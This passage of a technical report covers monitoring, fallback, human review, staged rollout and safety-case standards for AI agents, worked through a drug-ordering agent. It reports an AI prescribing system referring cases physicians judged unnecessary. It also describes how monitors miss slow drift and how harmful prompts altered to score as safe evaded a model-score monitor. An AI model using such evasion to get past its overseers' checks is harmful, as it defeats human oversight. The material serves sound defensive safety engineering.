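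Leong also simulated weaker shifts, in which only some of the new prompts were unusual. When 12% were unusual, a CUSUM took 88 prompts to detect the shift, while the window method took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the shifts. At 4%, the CUSUM took 931 prompts. The window method's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from several sources, such as coding questions and creative writing. Operators therefore need to set thresholds using normal data as varied as their real traffic.

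### What monitors miss

Some events end before there is enough evidence for a test to detect them. If hospitals take 125 units a day for six days, the total reaches 750, the most that the center's limits allow for. The upper sum grows by 15 a day and ends at 90, so the CUSUM raises no alarm. At 127 units a day, the alarm comes on the sixth day, when end-of-day stock has already fallen below the reserve. Only stock held in advance can protect the center from such a surge.

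A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose mean demand grows by 0.2 units a day and the center compares each day with the average of the previous 30. That average lags by only about three units, well within the allowance of 10, so the upper sum does not tend to grow steadily. After 100 days, mean demand has risen from 100 to 120 and the center is in the same danger as after a sudden rise. With a baseline fixed at 100, the CUSUM would usually detect the drift before the mean reached 115. Chauvin and colleagues' comparison of neighboring 24-hour periods can miss gradual changes in a model for the same reason. The center should update the baseline only after a person has reviewed the data and approved the new level.

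A demand monitor would also miss the six-day deliveries described earlier, because it tracks only demand. The center needs a separate monitor for delivery times and the regular shelf count to find errors in the stock record.

An attacker can choose inputs that look normal to the monitor. Leong used 22 harmful prompts that had been altered to make one model score them as safe. A monitor that tracked that model's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because the attack pushed the scores toward the range the monitor treated as normal.

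### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. SAS, which also makes statistical software, lists three ways to choose: by average time to an alarm, by error probability or by cost. For the last, the center can minimize

average cost per day = F/A + r × C × d,

where F is the cost of a false alarm, A is the average number of days between false alarms, r is the daily chance of a real shift, C is the cost of each day's delay, and d is the average delay. Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time and demand rises to 120 about once every 1,000 days. The table uses a standard approximation for A and d.

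| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Delay in days | Cost over 1,000 days if each day's delay costs $1,000 | The same, at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 | 6.4 | $23,000 | $81,000 |
| 80 | 168 | 8.4 | $14,400 | $90,000 |
| 100 | 465 | 10.4 | $12,600 | $106,000 |
| 120 | 1,290 | 12.3 | $13,100 | $124,000 |
| 140 | 3,500 | 14.3 | $14,600 | $143,000 |

Raising the threshold by 20 makes false alarms almost three times as rare and adds about two days of delay. If a day's delay costs $1,000, the best threshold is about 100. If it costs $10,000, the best is about 60, even though the center would then have a false alarm every two months. The cost of delay is hard to estimate when patients' health is at stake, but the table at least shows what cost a chosen threshold implies.

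False alarms become more frequent when an operator runs many monitors. If the center tracked 50 drugs with independent CUSUMs of this kind, it would have a false alarm about every 465/50 ≈ 9 days, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. Raising each threshold from 100 to about 178 would restore the overall rate to one false alarm every 465 days, but it would lengthen the average delay from 10 to 18 days. With betting tests, the center can average the wealth of all 50 gamblers and raise an alarm when the average reaches $100. The 1% guarantee then holds even if demand for the drugs is correlated, but a single gambler would need about $5,000 to trigger the alarm alone, which also takes about eight more days.

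Dai and colleagues would include shifts that the monitor misses and the staff's workload in the same trade-off. The center can measure all of these on its own records. It can add 20 units to each day's demand from a random date onward, run the monitor and count the days until the monitor responds. It can also run the monitor on the unaltered records to count the false alarms its staff would have had to investigate.

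## Falling back, handing over to people and widening the agent's authority

An alarm helps only if someone has decided in advance how to respond. Dai and colleagues propose a response that escalates in three steps. When a signal crosses its threshold, the system narrows the range of actions the agent can take. If the breaches continue, a conservative policy takes over, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorize each action before it takes effect. They would make the agent's authority depend on this monitoring and on people being ready to override the agent, however confident the model is.

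### A ladder of responses

The table adapts this scheme to the medical center and adds a final step, in which the agent loses its access altogether.

| Step | Trigger | Person responsible | Time available | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the agent's order must be within 20 units of the fallback's | The gate repairs four orders in 25 days | Duty buyer | Immediate effect; the buyer investigates within a day | The four orders, their corrections and the new range |
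| Fallback: the simple rule places the orders | One correction of more than 20 units, or another repair after narrowing | Duty buyer, after the gate has switched | The two-hour hold before an order goes out | Both proposed orders and the reason for switching |
| Approval: a person decides every order | A demand alarm, late deliveries, or a shelf count that contradicts the stock record | Inventory manager | Until the supplier's cut-off that day | The readings, the manager's choice and the reason |
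| Stop: the agent loses its access | An order reaches the supplier without passing the gate, or someone finds the log altered | Operations manager, though any buyer may act | None; the buyer acts at once | A copy of the agent's records and the name of whoever took over |

The center should choose the step that fits the cause of the alarm and need not work through the table in order. If the agent makes mistakes while demand is normal, the fallback can safely replace it. If average demand rises to 120 units a day, the fallback's target of 900 is also too low, and the center should go straight to approval. The inventory manager could raise the target to 1,020, which brings the chance of closing below the reserve back to 0.11%. The dock can receive 60 units a day more than hospitals now take, so the extra 120 units have to be ordered over two days, and the first of them arrive five days later.

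Narrowing the agent's authority must still leave it a safe choice. If hospitals take 120 units a day, a cap of 100 guarantees a shortage. The table therefore ties the agent's order to the fallback's instead of lowering the agent's maximum.

As with automatic switching, the rule for giving authority back should be stricter than the rule for taking it away. The manager might, for example, restore the agent only after 30 consecutive proposals that the gate would not have changed. An agent that needs repairs on 10% of its orders would pass about 4% of the time, while one with the normal rate of 2% would pass about 55% of the time. An agent working normally may therefore need several attempts, but this does little harm while the fallback is working.

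### Why switching off can be dangerous

The center has no obvious safe state, unlike many machines, which are safe when switched off. Suppose staff shut down the agent early on a Monday and nobody takes over the ordering. Deliveries from earlier orders keep arriving until Friday, so the shelf looks normal all week. At average demand, the center closes with 200 units on Saturday, 100 on Sunday, which is below its reserve, and none on the following Monday. An order placed that day would not arrive until Saturday.

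Missing even one order raises the chance of closing below the reserve on the day its delivery was due from 0.11% to about 17%. If demand has already risen to 120 units a day, the chance is 27% with an order from the outdated fallback and 96% with no order. Ordering therefore has to continue when the center stops the agent, with the fallback as the default until a person decides otherwise.

A power grid cannot simply stop either, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Dai and colleagues describe a fallback with several levels. Operators first change generators' output to leave more spare capacity (conservative redispatch). Automatic protection acts next, and as a last resort operators cut off some customers in a controlled way to save the rest of the network. These cuts harm people, so planners have to choose in advance who would lose supply.

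The safe state for a driverless car depends on where it is. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. Stopping is right when a lane on a fast road is flooded. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down in that situation without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. But when hundreds of cars in a city become unsure at once, stopping creates a different hazard.

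### When a whole fleet asks for help

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled and blocked streets. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. As the outage continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

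Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. The two accounts are compatible, because requesting help is sensible when one car cannot interpret a situation, but the outage caused the same problem in many cars at once. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, so remote help may have been harder to give. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which staff may struggle to sort out if they handle each car separately.

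Operators can calculate in advance how many requests a team can absorb. In an invented example, ten remote staff support 840 cars. Each car asks for help about once an hour, so 14 requests arrive every minute, and each takes 30 seconds on average. The team's limit is 20 a minute. If requests arrive independently and handling times vary randomly, the average wait is

W = C × s / (c − λs),

where c is the number of staff, λ is the rate of requests, s is the average handling time, and C is the chance that everyone is busy, which comes from a standard formula called Erlang C.

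| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 22% | 2 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 20 or more | 100% | 100% | Keeps growing |

On an ordinary day this team looks overstaffed. Suppose a blackout makes every moving car ask for help three times an hour. Requests jump to 42 a minute, and the queue grows until 440 cars are stopped and the 400 still moving produce only 20 requests a minute. The average wait is then about 22 minutes. To keep up with 42 requests a minute, the operator would need at least 22 staff, or it could let the cars settle two-thirds of the requests themselves, which would bring the load back to 14 a minute. Waymo seems to have chosen something closer to the second option, since it announced a fleet-wide update that gives cars more information about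 regional outages.

For requests that all arrive together, a simpler formula is enough. A team of c people who each need s minutes per decision can answer

N = c × T / s

requests within a deadline of T minutes. Suppose a company runs agents for 200 drugs, and three buyers share the approvals. With ten minutes per decision and a two-hour hold, they can handle 36 orders. If a flu epidemic sets off the demand alarm for all 200 drugs in one morning, the other 164 orders will still be waiting when the hold ends. Approving them automatically would remove the check, and canceling them would cause shortages. The system should send the fallback's order for each drug, and buyers should start with the drugs whose shortage would do the most harm.

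Unnecessary requests also use up reviewers' capacity. Utah has been testing an AI system from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that, in early results, the system referred 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. Almost 9% of all cases were therefore referrals that physicians did not judge appropriate. That much caution may be acceptable in medicine, but an operator has to account for the extra referrals when deciding how many reviewers to hire.

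### When the reviewer is wrong

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the Waymo had behaved correctly until it requested help. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

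One remedy is to make it easier for people to add caution than to remove it. For example, one person could be allowed to keep a car waiting, but two would have to agree before it could drive past a possible school bus. The center's rules already work this way, because a buyer can cancel an order or switch to the fallback but cannot approve a breach of a hard limit. When a limit depends on interpreting camera images rather than on a number, waiting for a second person means the car blocks traffic for longer.

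Overloaded reviewers also tend to follow the machine, as Cummings warns, and fear of blame may make this worse. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A reviewer who expects to be judged more harshly for disagreeing with the AI has a reason to go along with it even when it seems wrong. The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8% when the jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

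In a second study that Nonalgorithmic cites, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. These studies measured blame, not accuracy, but the second suggests that it could be useful for the center's buyer to write down an order before seeing the agent's. Doing so would also show whether the buyer was thinking independently.

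Utah's AI office posted a draft law on November 24, 2026, that defines *meaningful review* of clinical AI. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. As Nonalgorithmic reports, the draft lists five things that do not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs;
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it;
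- making sure only that the software worked or that the paperwork is filled in;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

The center's two-hour hold is not meaningful review by this definition. Orders of up to 150 units go out unless the buyer cancels them, so only larger orders, about two a year, get a real human decision. This is defensible because the gate checks every order, but the center should not count the hold as a second full safeguard.

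The center can measure its reviewers just as it measures its gate. Testers could add faulty orders to the approval queue, blocked from reaching the supplier, and count how many the buyer approves. A buyer who catches 30 out of 30 probably misses fewer than about 10% of errors like those. Buyers also need practice. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace staff in infrastructure, and a handover fails if nobody remembers how to do the job. Having buyers place all the orders themselves for one week every quarter would keep them able to do the job and show how long it takes.

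### Widening authority in stages

The same ladder, climbed in the other direction, gives a way to introduce an agent. The usual stages are:

1. *Shadow running*: the agent makes proposals, but people or existing software make the decisions.
2. *Approval of every action*: the agent acts only after a person agrees.
3. *Review afterwards*: the agent acts alone, and a person checks every action later.
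4. *Sampling*: a person checks only some of the actions.

Shadow running is the safest stage, but it leaves out the effects of the agent's own decisions. At the center, each morning's stock would result from the buyer's orders, so the agent would never have to deal with overstocking that its own orders might have caused. Approval has a similar weakness, because good outcomes may be due to the person who corrected the agent.

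Utah's pilot with Nolla Health follows these stages closely. The startup's AI has issued new acne prescriptions since October 2026. A company adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The table combines the stages reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) with the 95% upper bounds from the 3/n rule.

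| Stage | Review | Minimum length | If no patient has a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians separately approve every prescription | Four weeks | Rate below about 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks | Rate below about 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None stated | Depends on how many patients the company follows up |

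KSL describes the second group as the next 500 or so patients. If the 500 instead include the first 100, the second stage adds only 400 patients and its bound is 0.75%.

A first stage with no serious events is little evidence that the AI is safe alone. Two physicians would have to miss a dangerous prescription before it could harm anyone, so the 3% bound applies to the AI and the physicians together. The second stage is the first real test of the AI's own prescriptions. A rate just below 0.6% would still mean almost 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. Doctors have decades of evidence that the true rate for topical acne creams is far lower, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug with dangerous side effects.

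To move to the next stage, Nolla also needs 95% agreement with physicians and written approval from the state. Five disagreements among 100 patients would meet the target, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. With 25 among 500, it could be as high as about 7%. Disagreement does not always mean that the AI was wrong. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals at first and with 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, so much of the initial disagreement may have come from the first reviewer. The same system would fail a 95% target with one reviewer but pass with two, so the rules must state how to count agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that this sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data.

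Sampling saves work but can miss a new fault. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and starts getting one in 100 wrong. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten wrong prescriptions. Nolla's rule that a physician reviews every side effect will catch some of these errors, but only after a patient has been affected.

A staged plan works only if the operator is willing to stay at a stage. Doctronic planned to have physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program in April 2026. The program continued, but Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that in November a practitioner was still authorizing every request.

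The center's schedule is slower because its agent places one order a day. A hundred approved orders take more than three months, and 500 more take over 16 months. Even if all 600 were sound, the agent could place almost two bad orders a year. The center should therefore rely on simulation and on the proof of its gate for evidence about rare failures, and use the live stages to check whether the real operation behaves like the simulated one.

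### When an update sends the agent back a stage

Waymo's 2025 recall shows how an update can undo a good record. Its cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release of August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, gives these dates:

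- mid-September: Waymo deploys the release widely;
- September 22: the first known incident;
- October: engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause;
- November 5 to 17: Waymo installs a fix in stages;
- December 2: Waymo decides on a formal recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles.

No collisions occurred, but police issued 12 citations. The first known incident came about a month after the software's release, when Waymo had already deployed it widely. A limited rollout may include too few encounters with school buses to reveal such a fault, so passing a rollout stage is weak evidence that the software handles rare situations safely, unless testers create those situations on purpose.

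The part that went wrong was also different from the one engineers had changed. The center should therefore assess a change by whether it could alter an order, not by how small it looks.

| Change | What the center does |
|---|---|
| One that cannot affect orders, such as a new report layout | Repeats the standard tests and leaves the agent at its stage |
| A new model version, prompt or tool | Returns to shadow running, then to approval of every order |
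| A new gate, fallback or limit | Repeats the proofs and the tests with wrong records, while a buyer approves every order |
| A new supplier, drug or delivery time | Repeats the hazard analysis and starts again from shadow running |

An agent that returns to an early stage after every update could stay there permanently, since suppliers release new models every few months. The center can shorten the stages by replaying old cases, which takes under an hour. If the new version makes acceptable decisions on 300 independent recorded mornings, it probably makes unacceptable ones on fewer than 1% of similar mornings. Thirty days of approvals might then be enough instead of 100. The recorded mornings should include past emergencies, or the replay, like a limited rollout, won't test how the agent handles them.

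The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval, signed by all parties, for any amendment to Nolla's proposal and safety protocol.

Urgent safety fixes are harder to handle because they need testing too. Testing a fix for weeks leaves the fault in use, but skipping the tests may introduce a new one. Waymo validated and installed its fix over 12 days, and the last of the 12 citations dates from November 14, during that period. By then, Waymo had written to Austin's school district about software updates. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district counted 19 incidents, five of them after that letter, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. An operator can impose such a restriction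 within hours and lift it once the fix has passed its tests. The center could similarly run its fallback or the previous version of the agent while it tests the new one.

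## Meeting the standards and writing the safety case

After the medical center gathers its evidence, an assessor outside the project has to judge whether it is enough. Standards and laws set out what the assessor will expect, and a *safety case* organizes the evidence into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How functional safety works

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a controller that shuts a gas valve when the pressure rises too far. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and many industries have adapted it to their own equipment. The second edition, from 2010, is still in use. Voting on the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the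 expected publication date.

Engineers who follow the standard identify the hazards, decide how far to reduce each risk, and assign a *safety function* to reduce it. At the center, the gate performs a safety function by checking each order against the hard limits. The engineers then give each function one of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The table uses the bands in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

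| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in | Failures each time the function has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

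The hourly rates apply to functions that have to act more than once a year, and the last column to those that act less often. If 5% of the agent's daily orders are unsafe, the gate has to act about 18 times a year, so the hourly rates apply. Suppose the center's managers will accept one wrong approval in 1,000 years. This is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which falls in SIL 2. The gate may then miss no more than one unsafe order in about 18,000.

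A safety case can claim much less for the alternatives to a gate. For an ordinary control system, HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An agent that nobody has assessed as a safety system would be in this category, however good its record. HSE also assumes that a person who has to respond to a problem typically fails one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best. If a buyer were the center's only safeguard, about two of the 18 unsafe orders would get through each year.

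### Why the methods assume software that people can inspect

Engineers can measure how often hardware fails at random as parts wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, acknowledges that the probability of such *systematic failures* generally cannot be quantified. It still lets developers treat the target failure rate as met if they have followed every requirement. A SIL 2 rating for software therefore shows how carefully people built it, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a million hours.

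This approach works only if people can specify and inspect the software. The draft software part, summarized in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires developers to specify each safety function and use stricter methods for more demanding ones. An assessor can then take the storage limit from the center's specification, find the line of code that enforces it and check the tests for that line.

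A language model contains no such line. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explains that developers of learned functions rely less on a specification and more on data. It adds that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. A model that keeps learning after release is even harder to assess, because its behavior drifts from what engineers tested.

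### Where AI fits

TR 5469 is non-binding guidance. It classifies AI by how well existing methods can assure it and by how it affects safety, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains. Existing methods are sufficient for class I, partly sufficient for class II and insufficient for class III. Six usage levels describe how the AI affects safety. At A1, AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At D, AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and restricted the AI's behavior.

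The hydrogen project uses AI at level D. A model predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows operators the result, while a separate emergency system with conventional logic can shut the plant down. The center's agent would almost certainly be in class III, but the center could try to show that the agent is also at level D. To do that, the center would have to prove that the agent cannot bypass or tamper with the gate.

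The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software, and class II if developers also follow a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III. The computer that runs a class III model can still have a SIL rating, but the rating applies only to the hardware. An operator that wants to use a language-model agent under this standard therefore has to assign the safety function to something simpler.

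TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control a system that conventional functions keep safe, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The center uses AI in the second way, and also in the third if a language model helps write the proof for its gate. Comments on the third part of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on April 11, 2026.

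Researchers are also looking for measurements that functional-safety assessors could use. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. These results would help the center estimate how often its gate has to act, but they would not give the agent a SIL.

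### Road vehicles

Three documents cover different technical safety problems in cars. ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with designs that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognize a school bus in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing and an assurance argument that the manufacturer has to re-evaluate regularly while the cars are in use.

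ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that engineers lack such figures for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and otherwise return control to the driver. The same problem arises whenever a learned model has to perform the safety function. The center avoids it for the storage limit because its gate, rather than a learned model, performs the safety function.

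UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, starts from the safety case instead. Its lead author was Koopman, who commented on the San Francisco outage. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address but lets the developer choose the technology and methods, so it can apply to any kind of learned model.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and continuous monitoring, and their cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also document a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The rules cover trucks as well as passenger vehicles, so they matter for freight.

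The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes an official of the responsible working party, who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. Global Issues reported in June that they would take effect in about a month, but the official's date is more specific.

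### Aircraft

Aviation has the strictest tradition of inspecting software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. It requires more work the more harm a failure could cause, on a scale from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic).

A learned model breaks this chain, because a machine produces the detailed design and nobody can trace its parts to a required function. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on this problem since 2019. Its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that learn from labeled examples and do not change after training. Developers may not use it above level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

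The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target date has moved from June to December 31, 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists the document as a draft. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, planned for June 2027. Until then, the draft offers no route to compliance for the controllers in the previous sections that learned this way, or for language-model agents.

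### Power grids and other infrastructure

NERC's planning standards, described earlier, require the grid to survive defined failures, whether a person or an agent controls the generators. Other NERC standards require certified staff in the control room. An agent cannot hold a certificate, so a certified person has to remain responsible for its decisions. None of these standards includes a test for the quality of a learned model.

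The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, check its data, document its design, record its actions, and make human oversight possible. The organization that uses it must keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Suppliers of these infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance.

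These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as one if its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

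A utility with a proven gate might therefore argue that its dispatch agent only improves performance. Accepting this argument would reward good design, but it would also exempt the agent from the Act's logging and oversight requirements, which are useful if the gate's data are wrong. The medical center would probably fall outside the infrastructure category because the list does not include medicine supply.

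### What applies where

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Document | Where it applies | Main demand | Status | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | An integrity level for each safety function, with methods to match | 2010 edition in use; third expected in early 2027 | Draft third edition covers some learned models, but not class III |
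| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | None; guidance only | Published in 2024 | Learned models in general; nothing specific to language-model agents |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same | Processes, methods and designs for AI and safety | Draft | The same |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Reduce hazards from designs that work as intended but perform too poorly | Published in 2022 | Learned models, in an annex |
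| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Requirements, data checks, tests and an argument for AI components | Published in 2024 | Learned models |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and similar products | A safety case with independent assessment | In use since 2020 | Any technology |
| DO-178C | Software on aircraft | Code that developers can trace to requirements and tests | In use since 2011 | Neither learned models nor language-model agents |
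| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Controlled data, training and testing | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Some fixed learned models; not language-model agents |
| NERC standards | The North American grid | A network that survives defined failures; certified operators | In force | Any technology, but no specific rules for AI |
| UN driving rules | Vehicles with full automation | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring | Adopted June 24, 2026; expected in force January 2027 | Any technology |
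| EU AI Act | AI safety components in listed infrastructure | Risk management, logs and human oversight | Duties apply from December 2, 2027 | Learned models and language-model agents |

No document in the table gives detailed technical requirements for a language-model agent that runs an operation. The EU AI Act covers such agents but leaves most of the engineering requirements to standards that committees are still writing. An operator that wants to use such an agent today has to write its own safety argument.

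### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Under the draft of IEC 61508, a safety case is one way to show that a system meets the standard. The case starts with a *claim*, which somebody could in principle show to be false. *Evidence* is a record such as a proof, a test result or an inspection. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

One claim in the center's safety case is that the gate never approves an order that would overfill the store. The evidence is a machine-checked proof. The argument is that the proof covers every possible combination of stock, open orders and new order, and that the center runs exactly the code in the proof.

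A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any part of this. The center might discover that:

- the log contains an approved order that took the stock position to 1,250, which contradicts the claim;
- the proof covers last month's version of the gate, so the evidence is out of date;
- the proof is correct for the recorded stock, but the record is wrong, so the argument does not reach the real shelf.

The people writing the safety case have to record each serious doubt and deal with it. They can find more evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. If a doubt remains, a named manager can accept it openly. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) bases its approach on *Assurance 2.0*, a method that makes such doubts a formal part of the case.

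Whoever writes the safety case also has to decide how far it relies on the AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that making a model more reliable is welcome but does not amount to assurance, which needs a justified limit on how often the system fails. Since nobody understands a model's internal workings well enough to justify such a limit, Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts. The alternative is to rely more on the model if it has been carefully trained and tested. They accept that a driverless car needs both approaches, because the guard itself may need AI to recognize other vehicles.

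### A safety case for the distribution center

The center can mostly follow the first approach. Its main claim could be:

*With the agent placing orders, the center runs out of the drug on no more than one day in 50 years, provided that demand averages 100 units a day, the correlation between days is at most 0.3, and every order arrives complete after five days.*

The argument is that the agent cannot cause more shortages than the fallback would, because the gate never lets the stock position end up below the fallback's target. In the stress test, the fallback had about 5 stock-outs per 100,000 days under these conditions. The argument depends on several other claims, and the center must also show that the agent does not create a different hazard by ordering too much.

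| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list leaves out nothing serious | STPA records, past incidents, a review by warehouse and hospital staff | A danger that nobody involved has met before |
| The limits and the fallback prevent shortages | The calculation behind the 900 target, a proof for the fallback, stress tests | A correlation estimated from a few years with one epidemic |
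| The gate approves only orders within the limits | A machine-checked proof, plus orders that should pass and orders that should fail | Someone may have written the wrong rule |
| Every order goes through the gate | Attempts to get around it; the supplier's list compared with the gate's log | A buyer who phones in an order |
| The records match the real stock | Blind counts, the supplier's list of open orders, tests with wrong records | Staff who count expired units as usable |
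| Deliveries arrive complete after five days | Arrival times at the dock, a contract with the supplier | A crisis that delays drivers and raises demand together |
| Staff notice changes and respond in time | Monitors tested on altered records, practice handovers | Ten days to detect a rise in demand, then five for extra stock to arrive |
| The agent does not let much of the drug expire | Simulated years compared with the fallback, then orders under review | A model update that changes how much it orders |

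Only the last claim depends on the agent's judgment, so the results from simulation and staged release belong mainly there.

The doubts add up. If an argument needs n claims, and d₁ to dₙ are the chances that each is false, then

confidence in the whole argument ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

If there is a 5% doubt about each of the eight claims, the center can only say it is at least 60% confident that they all hold, or 66% confident if the doubts are independent. To reach 95%, it has to reduce the average doubt per claim to about 0.6%. These percentages are judgments and their second digit means little, but they show why many fairly convincing claims can add up to a weak case.

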